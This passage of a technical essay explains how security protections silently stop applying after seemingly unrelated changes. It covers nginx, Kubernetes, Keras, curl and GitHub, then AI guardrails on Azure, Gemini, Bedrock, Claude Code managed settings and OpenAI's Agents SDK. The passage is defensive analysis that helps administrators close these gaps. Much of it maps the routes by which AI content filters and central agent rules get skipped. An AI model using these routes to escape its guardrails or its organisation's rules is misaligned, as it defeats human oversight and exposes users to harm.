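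The nginx cases only partly support the claim of predictability. A `location` block with one header shows everything that `add_header` will send from it, but a block with no headers depends entirely on the levels above. The reader still has to know about inheritance and the condition that cancels it. The directive's name also suggests that it adds to inherited headers rather than replacing them. For years its manual page left out the rule, until Dounin proposed the missing paragraph in February 2014, in *Are headers set in the server block inherited to all location blocks*. The rule governs nearly every directive, but its absence from the page hid it from most people who looked there.

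LiteLLM is less predictable. It enforces a request limit set on the object that a custom handler returns, but it ignores a list of models set there unless two flags are on, and it ignores an overall budget whatever flags are set. Replacement would be easy to understand if the handler took over every check, or only the credential check. Performance is the valid defence, and it justifies letting operators skip the lookups, but not accepting `models=["small-model"]` from a handler and then letting that caller use every model.

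Replacement is reasonable when the custom part does the same job as what it replaces. A looser content security policy for one page is meant to replace the site's general policy, and a company's sign-in system can replace LiteLLM's check of its own keys. But a caching header does not prevent framing, and a sign-in system does not normally track what each team has spent on AI models.

Since version 1.72.2, LiteLLM has let a custom handler check a company's own credential and then return an existing virtual key, which LiteLLM authenticates through its normal path. The company replaces only the credential check, so the limits attached to the key should still apply. Using custom authentication with virtual keys requires an enterprise licence.

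## Protections missing from some back ends, plugins and regions

A custom handler in LiteLLM can return a list of permitted models, but the gateway ignores the list unless two flags are on. Software with interchangeable parts often has the same fault. The operator requests a protection through a shared interface, and the part in use has to implement it. If that part doesn't, the request may have no effect, even though the configuration still lists the protection as on.

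The invented file-sharing site could handle uploads this way:

```
store(file, region, malware_scan):
    if region is "north":
        if malware_scan is on: scan(file)
        write file to northern storage
    if region is "south":
        write file to southern storage
```

The southern branch never reads `malware_scan`. Scanning runs only when the operator has requested it and the part of the system in use carries out such requests, so moving the storage south stops the scanning without changing the setting. An administrator who printed the effective configuration would still see `malware_scan: on`. A safeguard switched off this way is therefore harder to find than a limit lost to a conditional default, which the same printout would have exposed.

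### Kubernetes network policies

Kubernetes runs applications on a *cluster* of machines, called *nodes*. The applications run in *pods*, small groups of programs that share a network address. By default, every pod accepts connections from every other pod. Google Cloud's *Control communication between Pods and Services using network policies* gives the example of an attacker who takes over a public front end and can then try to connect to a billing service several levels behind it.

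An administrator can restrict such connections with a *network policy*. The following one covers a namespace, a named division of the cluster, that holds the billing pods:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: block-incoming
  namespace: billing
spec:
  podSelector: {}          # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress]   # incoming traffic, with no sources allowed
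```

Kubernetes stores a network policy but leaves enforcement to a *network plugin*, a separate component that the administrator chooses. The version 1.36 manual page, *Network Policies*, warns that a policy has no effect unless the plugin supports it.

The administrator gets no such warning when submitting the policy. The server returns a success code and a copy of the stored object, which, according to the Kubernetes API reference, has a field for the desired behaviour but none for its current status. The command `kubectl describe networkpolicy` prints the policy in a readable form, and Google Cloud's sample output includes lines such as "Not affecting egress traffic". These lines only restate what the administrator wrote, though a reader could easily take them for observations about the network.

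| Cluster | Reply to the administrator | Stored policy | Another pod connects to billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | None | Allowed |
| Policy, and a plugin that enforces it | Success | Present | Blocked |
| Policy, and no plugin that enforces it | Success | Present | Allowed |

Ordinary testing doesn't distinguish the last two rows, because connections that the application needs and the policies allow will work in both clusters. The difference appears only when someone tries a connection that the policies should block. Developers often work on a cluster that wouldn't block it. According to minikube's *Network Policy*, a default installation of minikube, which runs a small cluster on one computer, does not support network policies.

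GKE, Google's managed version of Kubernetes, enforces network policies through a plugin, which can be either of two that Google manages or one that the customer installs. Without one, the policies do nothing. Google Cloud recommends removing all network policies from a cluster that has no such plugin, because they might unexpectedly block traffic if someone later installs one. Removing them also stops the configuration from listing protections that don't exist, although a careful administrator would want to keep a copy.

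Enforcement can also start later than the administrator expects. On clusters that use the Calico plugin, the change takes effect as GKE re-creates the nodes, which may not happen until the next maintenance window. A maintenance schedule meant to avoid disruption can therefore delay a protection the administrator has already requested.

### Gaps within a plugin that enforces policies

Even a suitable plugin may cover some pods and not others. A pod with the setting `hostNetwork: true` uses its node's network address instead of its own. An administrator might choose this for a monitoring program that needs to see the node's traffic. Google Cloud states that neither of its plugins enforces network policies for such pods. The monitoring program is no less exposed to attack than before, so the change is a safeguard flip.

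The setting can also weaken protection for other pods. Kubernetes does not define how network plugins must treat pods that use it, but according to its documentation, plugins most commonly treat their traffic as the node's own. A node can always connect to the pods running on it, regardless of policy. Under this approach, a monitoring pod that uses the setting could therefore connect to a billing pod on the same node despite the `block-incoming` policy.

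Amazon's plugin for EKS, its managed Kubernetes service, enforces network policies only on Linux nodes that run on EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service. The policies do not cover Windows nodes or Fargate, where AWS looks after the machines. A company that moves its billing pods to Fargate to avoid maintaining machines therefore loses the policies unless it enforces them another way, and Kubernetes allows all traffic by default. AWS's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies for Amazon EKS* adds that the policies apply only to pods that a Deployment creates. Deployments are Kubernetes' usual means of keeping copies of a pod running, so the policies do not cover a pod that an engineer starts by hand.

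A plugin can also lack support for a single field, and the result is often safer. A rule can allow a range of ports (numbered connection points) by giving the first port and an `endPort`. A plugin that does not support `endPort` applies the rule to the first port only, so a rule for ports 32000 to 32768 opens one port instead of 769, and the application's users soon complain. This fails closed because network policy rules only grant access, so once a policy has isolated a pod, ignoring one of its grants tightens the restriction.

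A plugin that ignores a whole network policy can leave pods exposed. Kubernetes' *KEP-2943* (2021), a proposal to improve feedback about policies, mentions that the Cilium plugin supported a list of up to 40 ports and did not create a policy with more. A policy with 41 ports would therefore have restricted nothing, and any pod not covered by another policy would have been open on every port. A blanket policy such as `block-incoming` guards against this because it keeps the pods isolated even if a more specific policy fails.

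The proposal would have added a status field in which plugins could report whether they could interpret a policy. Kubernetes included it as an early-stage feature in version 1.24 and withdrew it in January 2023. LWKD's *Week Ending April 30, 2023* (2023), a newsletter on Kubernetes development, said that the project "never really gained much steam" and that admission webhooks now covered many of the same needs. An admission webhook is a program the server calls before accepting an object, so a plugin can use one to reject a policy it can't carry out.

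Neither remedy helps much in a cluster with no enforcing plugin, because nothing there would fill in the status or reject the policy. The proposal treated reporting as the plugin's responsibility because only the plugin, not Kubernetes, can determine what happened to a policy. An empty status field might have suggested that no plugin was enforcing the policy, but it could also have meant that a working plugin hadn't reported. A user has to test the traffic to find out whether a policy is enforced. Kubernetes (2021) built a tool into its own test framework that shows the effect of policies on a standard set of pods.

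### Keras and the older file format

Keras is a Python library for building neural networks. A saved model can contain a Lambda layer, which holds Python code that the model's author wrote. That code can run on the computer of anyone who loads the file. The loading function's `safe_mode` option, on by default, blocks such layers from loading.

Keras's `safe_mode` option had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, whose names end in `.h5` or `.hdf5`. *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-9905 as republished in the public vulnerability database OSV, explains that the loading function sent these files to separate code for the old format without passing `safe_mode` along. A malicious file could therefore run code with the privileges of the program that loaded it, even if the user had explicitly set `safe_mode=True`. Keras gave no warning or error. The flaw has a severity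 score of 8.7 out of 10 and affected versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2. Version 3.11.3 fixed it.

Anyone who moved from the new format to the old one so that another tool could read the file also switched off the protection, through what looked like a compatibility choice. This case is worse than most because the person who supplies a model usually also chooses its format, so a malicious supplier can switch off the protection.

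Keras has since had to extend its protections to other code paths:

- Version 3.13.2, from January 2026, closed a gap in a layer that loads models saved by the TensorFlow library. According to *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, a repost of the release notes, that layer could previously load them without respecting `safe_mode`.
- Version 3.14.0 did not enforce the guard on Lambda layers when `safe_mode` had no value. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026) explains that this was the default when a program rebuilt a layer directly from its configuration, outside the usual loading function.
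- Version 3.14.1 applied its checks on the structure of HDF5 files to the legacy `.h5` format as well, according to *pypi Keras 3.14.1*.

The flaw in 3.14.0 is an example of the choice Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about. The code treated a missing value as permission to continue instead of requiring an explicit `False`.

### curl and its encryption libraries

curl is a program and library for transferring data, and many other applications contain it. It does not do its own encryption. For TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, whoever builds curl can choose among twelve libraries. Encryption alone doesn't protect a user who has connected to an impostor, so curl also has to check the server's identity, and in 2025 the project disclosed three combinations in which it did not.

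curl's *QUIC certificate check skip with wolfSSL* (2025) describes a failure to verify the server's certificate. It happened only when curl used the wolfSSL library and connected over QUIC (the transport that HTTP/3 uses) to a web address that identified the server by IP number instead of by name. curl's *No QUIC certificate pinning with wolfSSL* (2025) concerns pinning, in which the user specifies the public key that the server must have. curl's *missing SFTP host verification with wolfSSH* (2025) covers file transfers over SSH, a different encrypted protocol with its own libraries.

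| Vulnerability | Check that curl skipped | Condition | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4947 | Server certificate | wolfSSL, QUIC and an IP address | 8.8.0 to 8.13.0 | 8.14.0 |
| CVE-2025-5025 | Pinned public key | wolfSSL and HTTP/3 | 8.5.0 to 8.13.0 | 8.14.0 |
| CVE-2025-10966 | SSH host key | wolfSSH and SFTP | 7.69.0 to 8.16.0 | 8.17.0, which drops wolfSSH |

CVE-2025-4947 shows why testing can miss a safeguard that an unrelated setting switches off. curl skipped the certificate check only when it was built with wolfSSL, used HTTP/3 and connected to a server by IP address. An engineer who started with none of these conditions and changed each setting on its own could find the check working every time. But a user who already had a wolfSSL build and HTTP/3 could have lost the check by replacing a server's name with its IP address, perhaps to get around a DNS fault.

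Someone other than the user often chooses the library. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4947* reports that the flaw affects none of the curl versions the company supports, because Red Hat doesn't ship wolfSSL. Its versions also use a different SSH library, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10966* notes that nobody can change that choice once curl is built. The same command in the same version of curl could therefore check a server's identity on one computer but not on another.

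These flaws probably exposed few people. The curl project knew of no active exploits for any of the three, and rated two as medium severity and the wolfSSH flaw as low. It reasoned that hardly anyone used wolfSSH, since nobody had ever sent bug reports or comments about that code. This is likely right because, although users wouldn't notice a missing identity check, they would have noticed other ways in which the code was incomplete. The code also failed curl's tests.

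### Enforced code scanning on GitHub

GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, lets an organisation apply a *security configuration* to its repositories. If the organisation enforces the configuration, repository owners cannot switch its features on or off. One of these features is code scanning, which searches code for security flaws.

Scanning also needs GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs, and enforcement does not guarantee that Actions will be available. GitHub's *Security configuration enforcement* lists situations in which enforced code scanning will not apply, including when someone disables Actions in a repository where it was initially on, when a repository lacks the particular actions that scanning requires, and when the definition of which languages the scanner should skip is changed. The edition for GitHub Enterprise Server 3.19, which companies run on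 their own machines, adds the case where no self-hosted *runner* (the machine that carries out a job) with the label `code-scanning` is available.

The organisation has locked the scanning setting, but a repository's owner can still disable Actions, the service that scanning depends on. The owner might do this to save money or for security, since attackers can get in through automated jobs. Disabling Actions for either reason doesn't make the code less likely to contain flaws.

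When an enforced configuration controls a feature, a request to change that feature through GitHub's API appears to succeed but changes nothing. This protects the organisation from attempts to turn scanning off, but a script that relies on the response will record the wrong state. An administrator might make the same mistake after submitting a network policy to a cluster that can't enforce it.

### Regional gaps

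Cloud vendors often run a product in some locations but not others, and AI content filters vary in the same way. *Network policy disabled*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes a check on Terraform files, the text files that define cloud resources. The check flags Google Kubernetes clusters whose definition leaves network policies disabled. Datadog runs its service on several separate sites, and customers on two government sites see a notice that Datadog does not support the product there.

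Those customers presumably chose their site to satisfy rules about where government data may go, and that choice doesn't make a mistake in a Terraform file any less likely. The missing check doesn't affect traffic. A faulty file still creates a cluster, the cluster's pods can connect to one another, and Datadog's check doesn't warn anyone. Likewise, when any service that only detects problems is missing, activity continues without its alerts. A company can easily mistake the absence of alerts for good news, particularly if it has covered sites elsewhere and compares their results.

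When a filter is missing, traffic whose route depends on it stops, while other traffic continues unchecked, as with uploads to the file-sharing site's southern region.

### Announced and silent gaps

Datadog notifies customers of the gap before they rely on the check. Kubernetes and Keras also documented their limits, but the software then accepted the request without a warning. Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* still describes `safe_mode` as applicable only to the newer format. The reporter of CVE-2025-9905 acknowledged that the behaviour was in some sense intentional, and asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect from an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`. According to the advisory in OSV, none expected Keras to ignore the option, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and drawn from the reporter's own colleagues, but ordinary users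 are unlikely to predict the behaviour any better.

Documentation can also be wrong. curl's manual stated that pinning worked with wolfSSL but omitted the exception for HTTP/3, so an operator who checked it would have wrongly believed that pinning protected HTTP/3 connections.

curl's treatment of the certificate flaw shows how much can depend on an announcement. curl does not consider versions before 8.8.0 vulnerable to CVE-2025-4947. Certificate verification over QUIC did not work correctly in those versions either, but the documentation had said so. That is a reasonable way to decide what counts as a broken promise, but a poor guide to safety. An administrator who keeps an older version because the advisory lists it as "not affected" still can't rely on the check.

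Returning an error at the moment of the request is a more reliable way to tell users that a protection is missing. Google Cloud does this in one case, when an administrator uses GKE's API to enable network policies without naming a provider to enforce them. The person who reported the Keras problem proposed a similar error whenever `safe_mode` is on and the file is in the old format.

That proposal would cause more than the minor compatibility problems the reporter expected, since the reporter also described the `.h5` format as widespread. Because `safe_mode` is on by default, every program that loads an `.h5` file without setting the option would stop working until someone added `safe_mode=False`. Many people would add that to all their loading code and lose the protection for newer files as well. An error only for `.h5` files that contain a Lambda layer would affect far fewer people and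 still block the files that `safe_mode` is meant to block.

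## AI safeguards that differ by provider, endpoint and sign-in method

An application can often reach the same AI model by several routes. A company can call Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, and Bedrock has two *endpoints* (web addresses that accept requests). The model's answers should be much the same on every route, but the safeguards around it may differ.

Suppose the invented file-sharing site adds an AI assistant that answers questions about customers' files and runs commands on them. Its safeguards could sit in four layers, one of which may be a *guardrail*, a filter or classifier outside the model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls (its requests to run other programs).

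| Layer | Example of a safeguard | A change that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Client program | A rule against running certain commands | A sign-in method for which the program doesn't download the rule |
| Gateway | A budget for each team, as in LiteLLM | Calls that go straight to the provider |
| Provider's servers | A guardrail against violent content | A different endpoint or type of deployment |
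| Model | Trained refusals of harmful requests | A different model |

The first three changes don't alter the model, so its trained refusals still work. This makes a missing guardrail hard to notice. An engineer who tests the new route with an obviously harmful request will probably see a refusal and may assume the guardrail produced it.

A safeguard at one layer can also depend on another layer. When a company connects Anthropic's desktop app to a gateway, the provider behind the gateway can check risky actions in auto mode, but only if the gateway passes certain fields unchanged in both directions. According to Anthropic, a check built into the program takes over if the gateway drops the result, though Anthropic plans to remove this fallback.

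### Claude Code's server-managed settings

Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can write rules for Claude Code in a web console. Anthropic calls these rules *server-managed settings*. Every developer's copy of Claude Code downloads them at start-up and checks for updates every hour. They can include a list of denied commands, a ban on bypassing permission checks, a script that records every file edit, and the repositories that auto mode's classifier should trust. With a few exceptions, they override the developer's own settings.

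Whether the download happens at all depends on how the developer reaches the model. As of late 2026 the logic is roughly this:

```
if a cloud-provider variable is set:              skip the download
else if the API address is not Anthropic's:       skip the download
else if the credential is of an unsupported kind: skip the download
else: download the settings of the organisation
      that owns the credential
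```

For a company that has written its rules in the claude.ai console, the results are as follows:

| How the session connects | Rules it receives |
|---|---|
| Team or Enterprise login | The company's rules |
| OAuth token (a sign-in token) authorised for the company's organisation | The company's rules |
| API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers | Those of a separate Console organisation, if any |
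| Key supplied by a helper script | None |
| Workload identity federation | None |
| Bedrock, Foundry or another cloud provider | None |
| A gateway at the company's own address | None |

The Console row is easy to miss because the company may pay for both accounts and think of them as one. Anthropic treats them as two organisations, so an automated build that uses the company's Console key doesn't receive the rules its developers receive on their laptops.

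A security team might recommend two of the sign-in methods that stop the download. One uses a helper script to fetch a fresh key when a session needs one. The other, *workload identity federation*, lets an automated job prove its identity through the platform it runs on. Either can keep secrets out of configuration files. But an administrator who moves a job from a stored OAuth token to federation for that reason also removes the list of denied commands.

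Anthropic states that Claude Code turns off server-managed settings whenever the API address points to another host, "whatever the gateway forwards". A company could put a gateway in front of Claude to control spending, forward every request to Anthropic unchanged, and still lose those settings. This is a safeguard flip because a spending limit doesn't make Claude less likely to run a harmful command.

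### Why the central settings cannot restore themselves

Administrators can use server-managed settings to set environment variables on developers' machines, but they can't use them to clear a provider variable that a developer has set. That variable stops Claude Code from downloading the settings, including any correction made in the console.

Putting the correction in a settings file on each device doesn't restore the download either, because of the order in which Claude Code does things:

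1. It reads the variables in the developer's shell and personal settings file.
2. It decides whether the session qualifies for the download.
3. It applies the variables that administrators have set.

By the third step, the download of the organisation's rules has already been ruled out. A device-level correction can still change the session's provider, so a session could return to Anthropic's own service and still lack those rules. The developer can restore the download by removing the variable from the shell or by setting it to an empty value in the personal settings file, but the administrator can't restore it from the console.

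Claude Code keeps a copy of the last settings it downloaded, but it doesn't apply any network addresses or credentials in that copy until Anthropic's server confirms them. Otherwise, a tampered or outdated copy could redirect the request that would replace it. That risk is some reason for caution with downloaded settings, but it doesn't explain why a correction from a protected file on the device comes too late, and Anthropic gives no reason for that.

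Anthropic also offers an option that makes Claude Code exit if the download fails. The option doesn't cover these cases, because a session that skips the download starts without waiting for it.

### Other ways to deliver the rules

Anthropic recommends deploying the rules to the device, through the operating system's management tools or a protected settings file. Rules deployed this way work with every provider, and the operating system can stop the user from editing them. They don't apply to cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, so a company that uses those also needs server-managed settings.

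When both the server and the device supply managed rules, Claude Code by default checks the server first and, with certain exceptions, uses only the first source that supplies any policy setting. If the device file denies a command and the server supplies only some other policy, the device's rule can stop applying, much as adding one header in nginx cancels the inherited ones. An administrator can prevent this by keeping both copies complete or turning on an option that applies every source.

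Anthropic provides a self-hosted gateway, the Claude apps gateway, for companies that use Bedrock, Foundry or Google Cloud. Developers sign in to it, and Claude Code downloads the rules from there instead. This route is stricter at start-up than the ordinary one, because a client that can't reach the gateway normally exits.

Automated jobs can use an OAuth token, which a user generates with `claude setup-token` and authorises for the right organisation. An API key in the same job would override the token and apply the wrong organisation's rules. The token doesn't work with Claude Code's `--bare` option.

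Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the employer doesn't manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights, so they are weak protection against a determined employee. They are more useful against an agent's mistakes during ordinary work, when the user has no motive to bypass them but may not know that switching to a new provider has done so.

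### Content filters on Azure

Microsoft Foundry, the AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, has a default filter for text models. According to Microsoft, the filter blocks hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or above, in both prompts and answers. It also checks for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Microsoft builds the filter into its standard deployments. Most open-source models in the catalogue instead need *managed compute*, in which the customer pays by the hour for dedicated processors. Neither of two editions of Microsoft's deployment overview describes a filter that these customers get automatically. In the later edition, Microsoft lists content filtering for managed compute as "Not available in public preview" in one table, and in another directs customers to a separate screening service, as it did throughout the earlier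 edition.

An operator may end up using managed compute without deliberately choosing it, because Foundry's portal selects the deployment type to suit the model. Requests can go to the same project address with the same keys, so switching to an open-source model may take only a small change in the application. However, Microsoft advises against using the preview in production.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters on models sold by Azure. A customer who picks a model from the open-source site Hugging Face gets no built-in filter, and needs only to register for the preview. The Hugging Face model may also refuse fewer harmful requests than the model it replaces, which would add to the risk of having no filter.

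Filtering can also depend on the programming interface. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, serverless deployments in the older version of the portal are unfiltered when called through anything other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless the developer adds filtering separately. Microsoft warns that this increases the risk of exposing users to harmful content.

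Defaults also vary by model family. In the classic portal, Microsoft by default filters text but not images for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, while its default for OpenAI's vision models has no such exception. The default policy doesn't cover Whisper, a speech recognition model. One Microsoft page lists the default threshold for image generation as low, and another lists it as medium. A low threshold would block more, because it covers content of low severity and above.

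Microsoft's guardrails overview labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", but its own descriptions show the opposite. The low threshold flags content of low severity and above, while the high threshold flags only the most severe content, so an operator who trusts the labels and selects high for safety gets the weakest filter.

An agent built on a filtered model inherits the model's guardrail by default, but any guardrail that the customer assigns to the agent replaces the model's entirely. If a team gives its agent a guardrail that checks tool calls for attacks but has no violence check, the agent no longer checks prompts or answers for violence, even though the model's own guardrail still lists that check.

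On Microsoft Q&A, a user of the classic portal reported that a custom filter worked on the portal's test page but not when an agent called the same deployment. The respondent mentioned similar reports from other users but only guessed at the cause. Such reports are still a reason to test a filter through the route that customers will use.

### Gemini's default thresholds

Google's Gemini models have adjustable filters for categories such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, if a developer sets no threshold for a category, its filter is off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later. Developers cannot turn off some protections, such as those against content that endangers children.

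Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, a guide for app developers, contains an older description of the default, saying that it blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. If that was the default for the earlier model, a developer who relied on it and upgraded to Gemini 2.5 would have lost the filter without changing any safety setting. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the new default but still labels the medium threshold "(default)" in a sample request.

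Google justifies turning the filter off by citing "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the newer models need less filtering. If they do, the threat fell when the filter went off, and the upgrade is not a flip. Google gives no figures to support this, and the argument is weaker for an application with unusual needs, such as a homework helper for young children. Developers on Google Cloud also can't use logged safety scores to check whether harmful content has become rarer, because responses omit those scores when a filter is off.

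The same threshold can also have different effects on Google's two services. The Gemini API blocks content according to the probability that it is unsafe. Google Cloud's API by default blocks it if either the probability or the severity reaches the threshold. Take a reply with a low probability of being unsafe but a high severity, under a threshold that blocks only high scores:

| Service | Score that counts | Result |
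|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability: low | Allowed |
| Google Cloud's API, default method | Severity: high | Blocked |

A developer who moves from Google Cloud to the Gemini API for simpler billing could therefore copy every threshold correctly and still let more severe content through.

### Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock customers write their own guardrails, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that a request must refer to a guardrail to use it. If a new part of the application omits the reference, its requests go unfiltered unless an administrator has enforced a guardrail centrally.

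Bedrock has two endpoints, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists Guardrails as available only on `bedrock-runtime`. AWS recommends that endpoint for new applications, but `bedrock-mantle` has features it lacks, including built-in web search and long-running requests. A developer might switch to `bedrock-mantle` so that an assistant can search the web. The assistant would then lose Guardrails, and the threat from hostile instructions would probably grow because it would be reading more untrusted text.

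Code written for OpenAI's service works with either endpoint if the developer changes the address and the key. According to AWS's documentation, `bedrock-mantle` returns an error when a request uses structured outputs, an unsupported feature. The documentation doesn't mention an error for requests that specify a guardrail, so developers can't assume they will see one.

Guardrail support also depends on the model. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists 17 models without it, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. Bedrock fails closed by rejecting requests that name a guardrail with one of these models. The quickest fix is to remove the guardrail, which lets the request succeed but gives up the protection. A safer fix is to send the text to AWS's separate ApplyGuardrail operation, which works with any model.

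Administrators can prevent some of these gaps. AWS introduced access policies that reject requests that don't name the required guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). In April 2026, it extended central enforcement to whole organisations (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If the organisation, the account and the application each have a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three. This is safer than Azure's treatment of agents, because an application's guardrail can add restrictions but can't cancel the organisation's.

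According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a draft from January, when the feature was still in preview, administrators have to create and enforce a central guardrail separately in each region where they want it. An application that moves to a region they left out loses the enforced guardrail. The choice of model can also force an application onto `bedrock-mantle`, the endpoint without guardrails, because some models are available only there. The choice of region alone doesn't, since AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints* lists `bedrock-runtime` in every region that offers Bedrock.

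The draft also describes a setting for *input tags*, which applications use to mark the parts of a prompt that a guardrail should inspect. AWS advises administrators to choose "ignore", so that applications can't use the tags to keep text away from the enforced guardrail. However, the sample policy beside that advice uses "honor", so an administrator who copies it leaves applications able to do this.

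AWS says Guardrails enforcement covers all model invocations, but its testing instructions mention only operations that the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint lacks. That endpoint doesn't support Guardrails, so an administrator who needs them everywhere should probably block access to it.

### Guardrails in a chain of agents

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Its guardrails run inside the customer's application, so they would still work if the customer changed provider. But whether a guardrail runs depends on its agent's place in the chain. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

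Suppose a shop has one agent for refunds. Its input guardrail catches attempts at fraud, and its output guardrail removes card numbers from replies. The shop then adds agents to make the service more convenient:

| Order of agents | Refund agent's input guardrail | Refund agent's output guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | Runs | Runs |
| Reception, then refunds | Doesn't run | Runs |
| Refunds, then translation | Runs | Doesn't run |
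| Reception, refunds, then translation | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

In the last row, the refund agent still has both guardrails in its code, but neither runs, even though adding a receptionist doesn't make fraud less likely. A practical argument for the rule is that different agents need different checks, and running every check at every step would be slow. But a developer who reads only the refund agent's code would reasonably expect its guardrails to work wherever the agent is used.

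A *tool guardrail* avoids the problem because the developer attaches it to a tool. According to OpenAI's manual for the JavaScript edition, it runs every time an agent calls that tool. The shop could put the fraud check on the tool that issues refunds, so it would run before any money moved, whatever the order of the agents.

### What the user is told

| Choice | Safeguard affected | Default result | How the user can find out |
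|---|---|---|---|
| Use Claude Code through a cloud provider or gateway address | Organisation's central rules | Not downloaded | Documentation and diagnostic commands |
| Sign in to Claude Code with a helper script or federation | Organisation's central rules | Not downloaded | Documentation and diagnostic commands |
| Deploy an open-source model on Azure managed compute | Built-in content filter | None | Documentation |
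| Call an Azure serverless deployment through another API (classic portal) | Content filter | Off | Warning in the documentation |
| Use a Llama 3.2 vision model on Azure (classic portal) | Filter for images | None | Documentation |
| Assign a guardrail to an Azure agent | The model's guardrail | Replaced | Documentation |
| Use Gemini 2.5 or later with no thresholds set | Adjustable filters | Off | Documentation; no scores in Google Cloud's responses |
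| Leave the guardrail out of a Bedrock request | Bedrock guardrail | None, unless an administrator enforces one | Documentation |
| Move to `bedrock-mantle` | Bedrock guardrail | Unavailable | Documentation |
| Pick a Bedrock model without guardrail support | Bedrock guardrail | Unavailable | Error, if the request names a guardrail |
| Move a Bedrock application to another region | Enforced guardrail | None until an administrator sets it up there | Documentation |
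| Add an agent before or after another in the Agents SDK | The other agent's input or output guardrail | Doesn't run | Documentation |

Only the unsupported Bedrock model triggers a documented error that stops the application. In most of the other cases, the user has to look up the safeguard before making a seemingly unrelated change.

### Why providers leave these gaps

Some of the gaps exist because work is unfinished. Azure's managed compute is a preview, and AWS describes what `bedrock-mantle` "currently" offers. Anthropic says that several Claude Code features, including auto mode, depend on server capabilities that not every provider has. A provider can reasonably release a new route before every safeguard works on it, but it should reject a request for a missing safeguard. The structured outputs error shows that AWS can reject unsupported options on the new endpoint.

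Other differences come from contracts. Azure's guardrails cover models "sold by Azure", and Microsoft classifies Claude on Foundry as a non-Microsoft product. Anthropic operates the model there and applies its own protections. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Microsoft's filter also applies to Claude. The guardrails overview indicates that it does not, but the deployment overview lists Claude among the models on standard deployments, for which it describes filtering as built in.

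Even when another company's filter replaces the original, the application may not recognise its refusals. Azure's own filter can reject a prompt with an error, while the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, return a successful response marked as a refusal. If a company tracks harmful requests by counting errors and then switches to Claude, its count could fall to zero while the requests continue.

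Anthropic doesn't say why it withholds server-managed settings from sessions on other clouds. One likely reason is that a developer who signs in to Amazon hasn't shown Anthropic which organisation's rules should apply. This reason fits sessions that use a gateway less well, since their requests may still reach Anthropic under the organisation's own account.

### Data retention and misuse monitoring

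Providers also look for misuse in past requests. A reviewer who can read stored requests may notice that someone has split a harmful project into many harmless-looking questions, which a filter that checks one request at a time can miss. Microsoft lists both abuse detection and content filters among the protections at the endpoints it manages. However, customers often choose their access route to limit what the provider stores.

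Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. If the customer chooses hosting on Azure, Anthropic processes prompts and answers on Azure's infrastructure and stores any retained content there, including content flagged for review by its safety systems. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems, so choosing Azure for its location doesn't end Anthropic's monitoring.

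InfoQ (2026) was less reassuring for customers, reporting in July that flagged content could leave Azure for Anthropic to review. Anthropic may have changed its storage since then, or the two descriptions may cover different steps. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude on Foundry because of how the service handled data. For such a bank, the provider's ability to read flagged conversations is itself a risk.

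Some customers can arrange *zero data retention*, meaning the provider agrees not to keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic offers it to qualified accounts that use its own service. On Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud's service, it depends on the customer's agreement with the cloud provider, so switching services can also change who decides what to keep. According to an answer on Microsoft's question forum, Anthropic's terms cover storage and screening for harmful content for Claude.

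A filter that checks requests as they arrive can work without stored text, but later review by a person can't. A provider that kept only classifier scores might see that one account triggered the classifier unusually often, but a reviewer couldn't read the requests to check whether the classifier was right. Reducing retention lowers the risk that private data leaks, but not the risk of misuse. Whether this counts as a safeguard flip depends on whether the customer knew that monitoring relied on the stored data.

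Customers can make up part of the loss by keeping their own records. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log their activity for at least 30 days so they can investigate problems. The customer controls these logs but also has to review them. The customer also can't see whether the same person is misusing the model through another company's account.

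## Checks skipped in unattended, proxied or unsandboxed runs

When the file-sharing site moved its storage south, the code there never looked at the scanning setting. In other programs the code does reach the check, but it finds that it can't carry the check out, or guesses from its surroundings that none is needed, and continues. The site could receive uploads this way:

```
receive(upload):
    if the upload comes from this machine:
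        skip the password
    if the scanner does not answer:
        save the file unscanned
    else if the scanner is unsure:
        if an administrator is present: ask
        else: save the file
```

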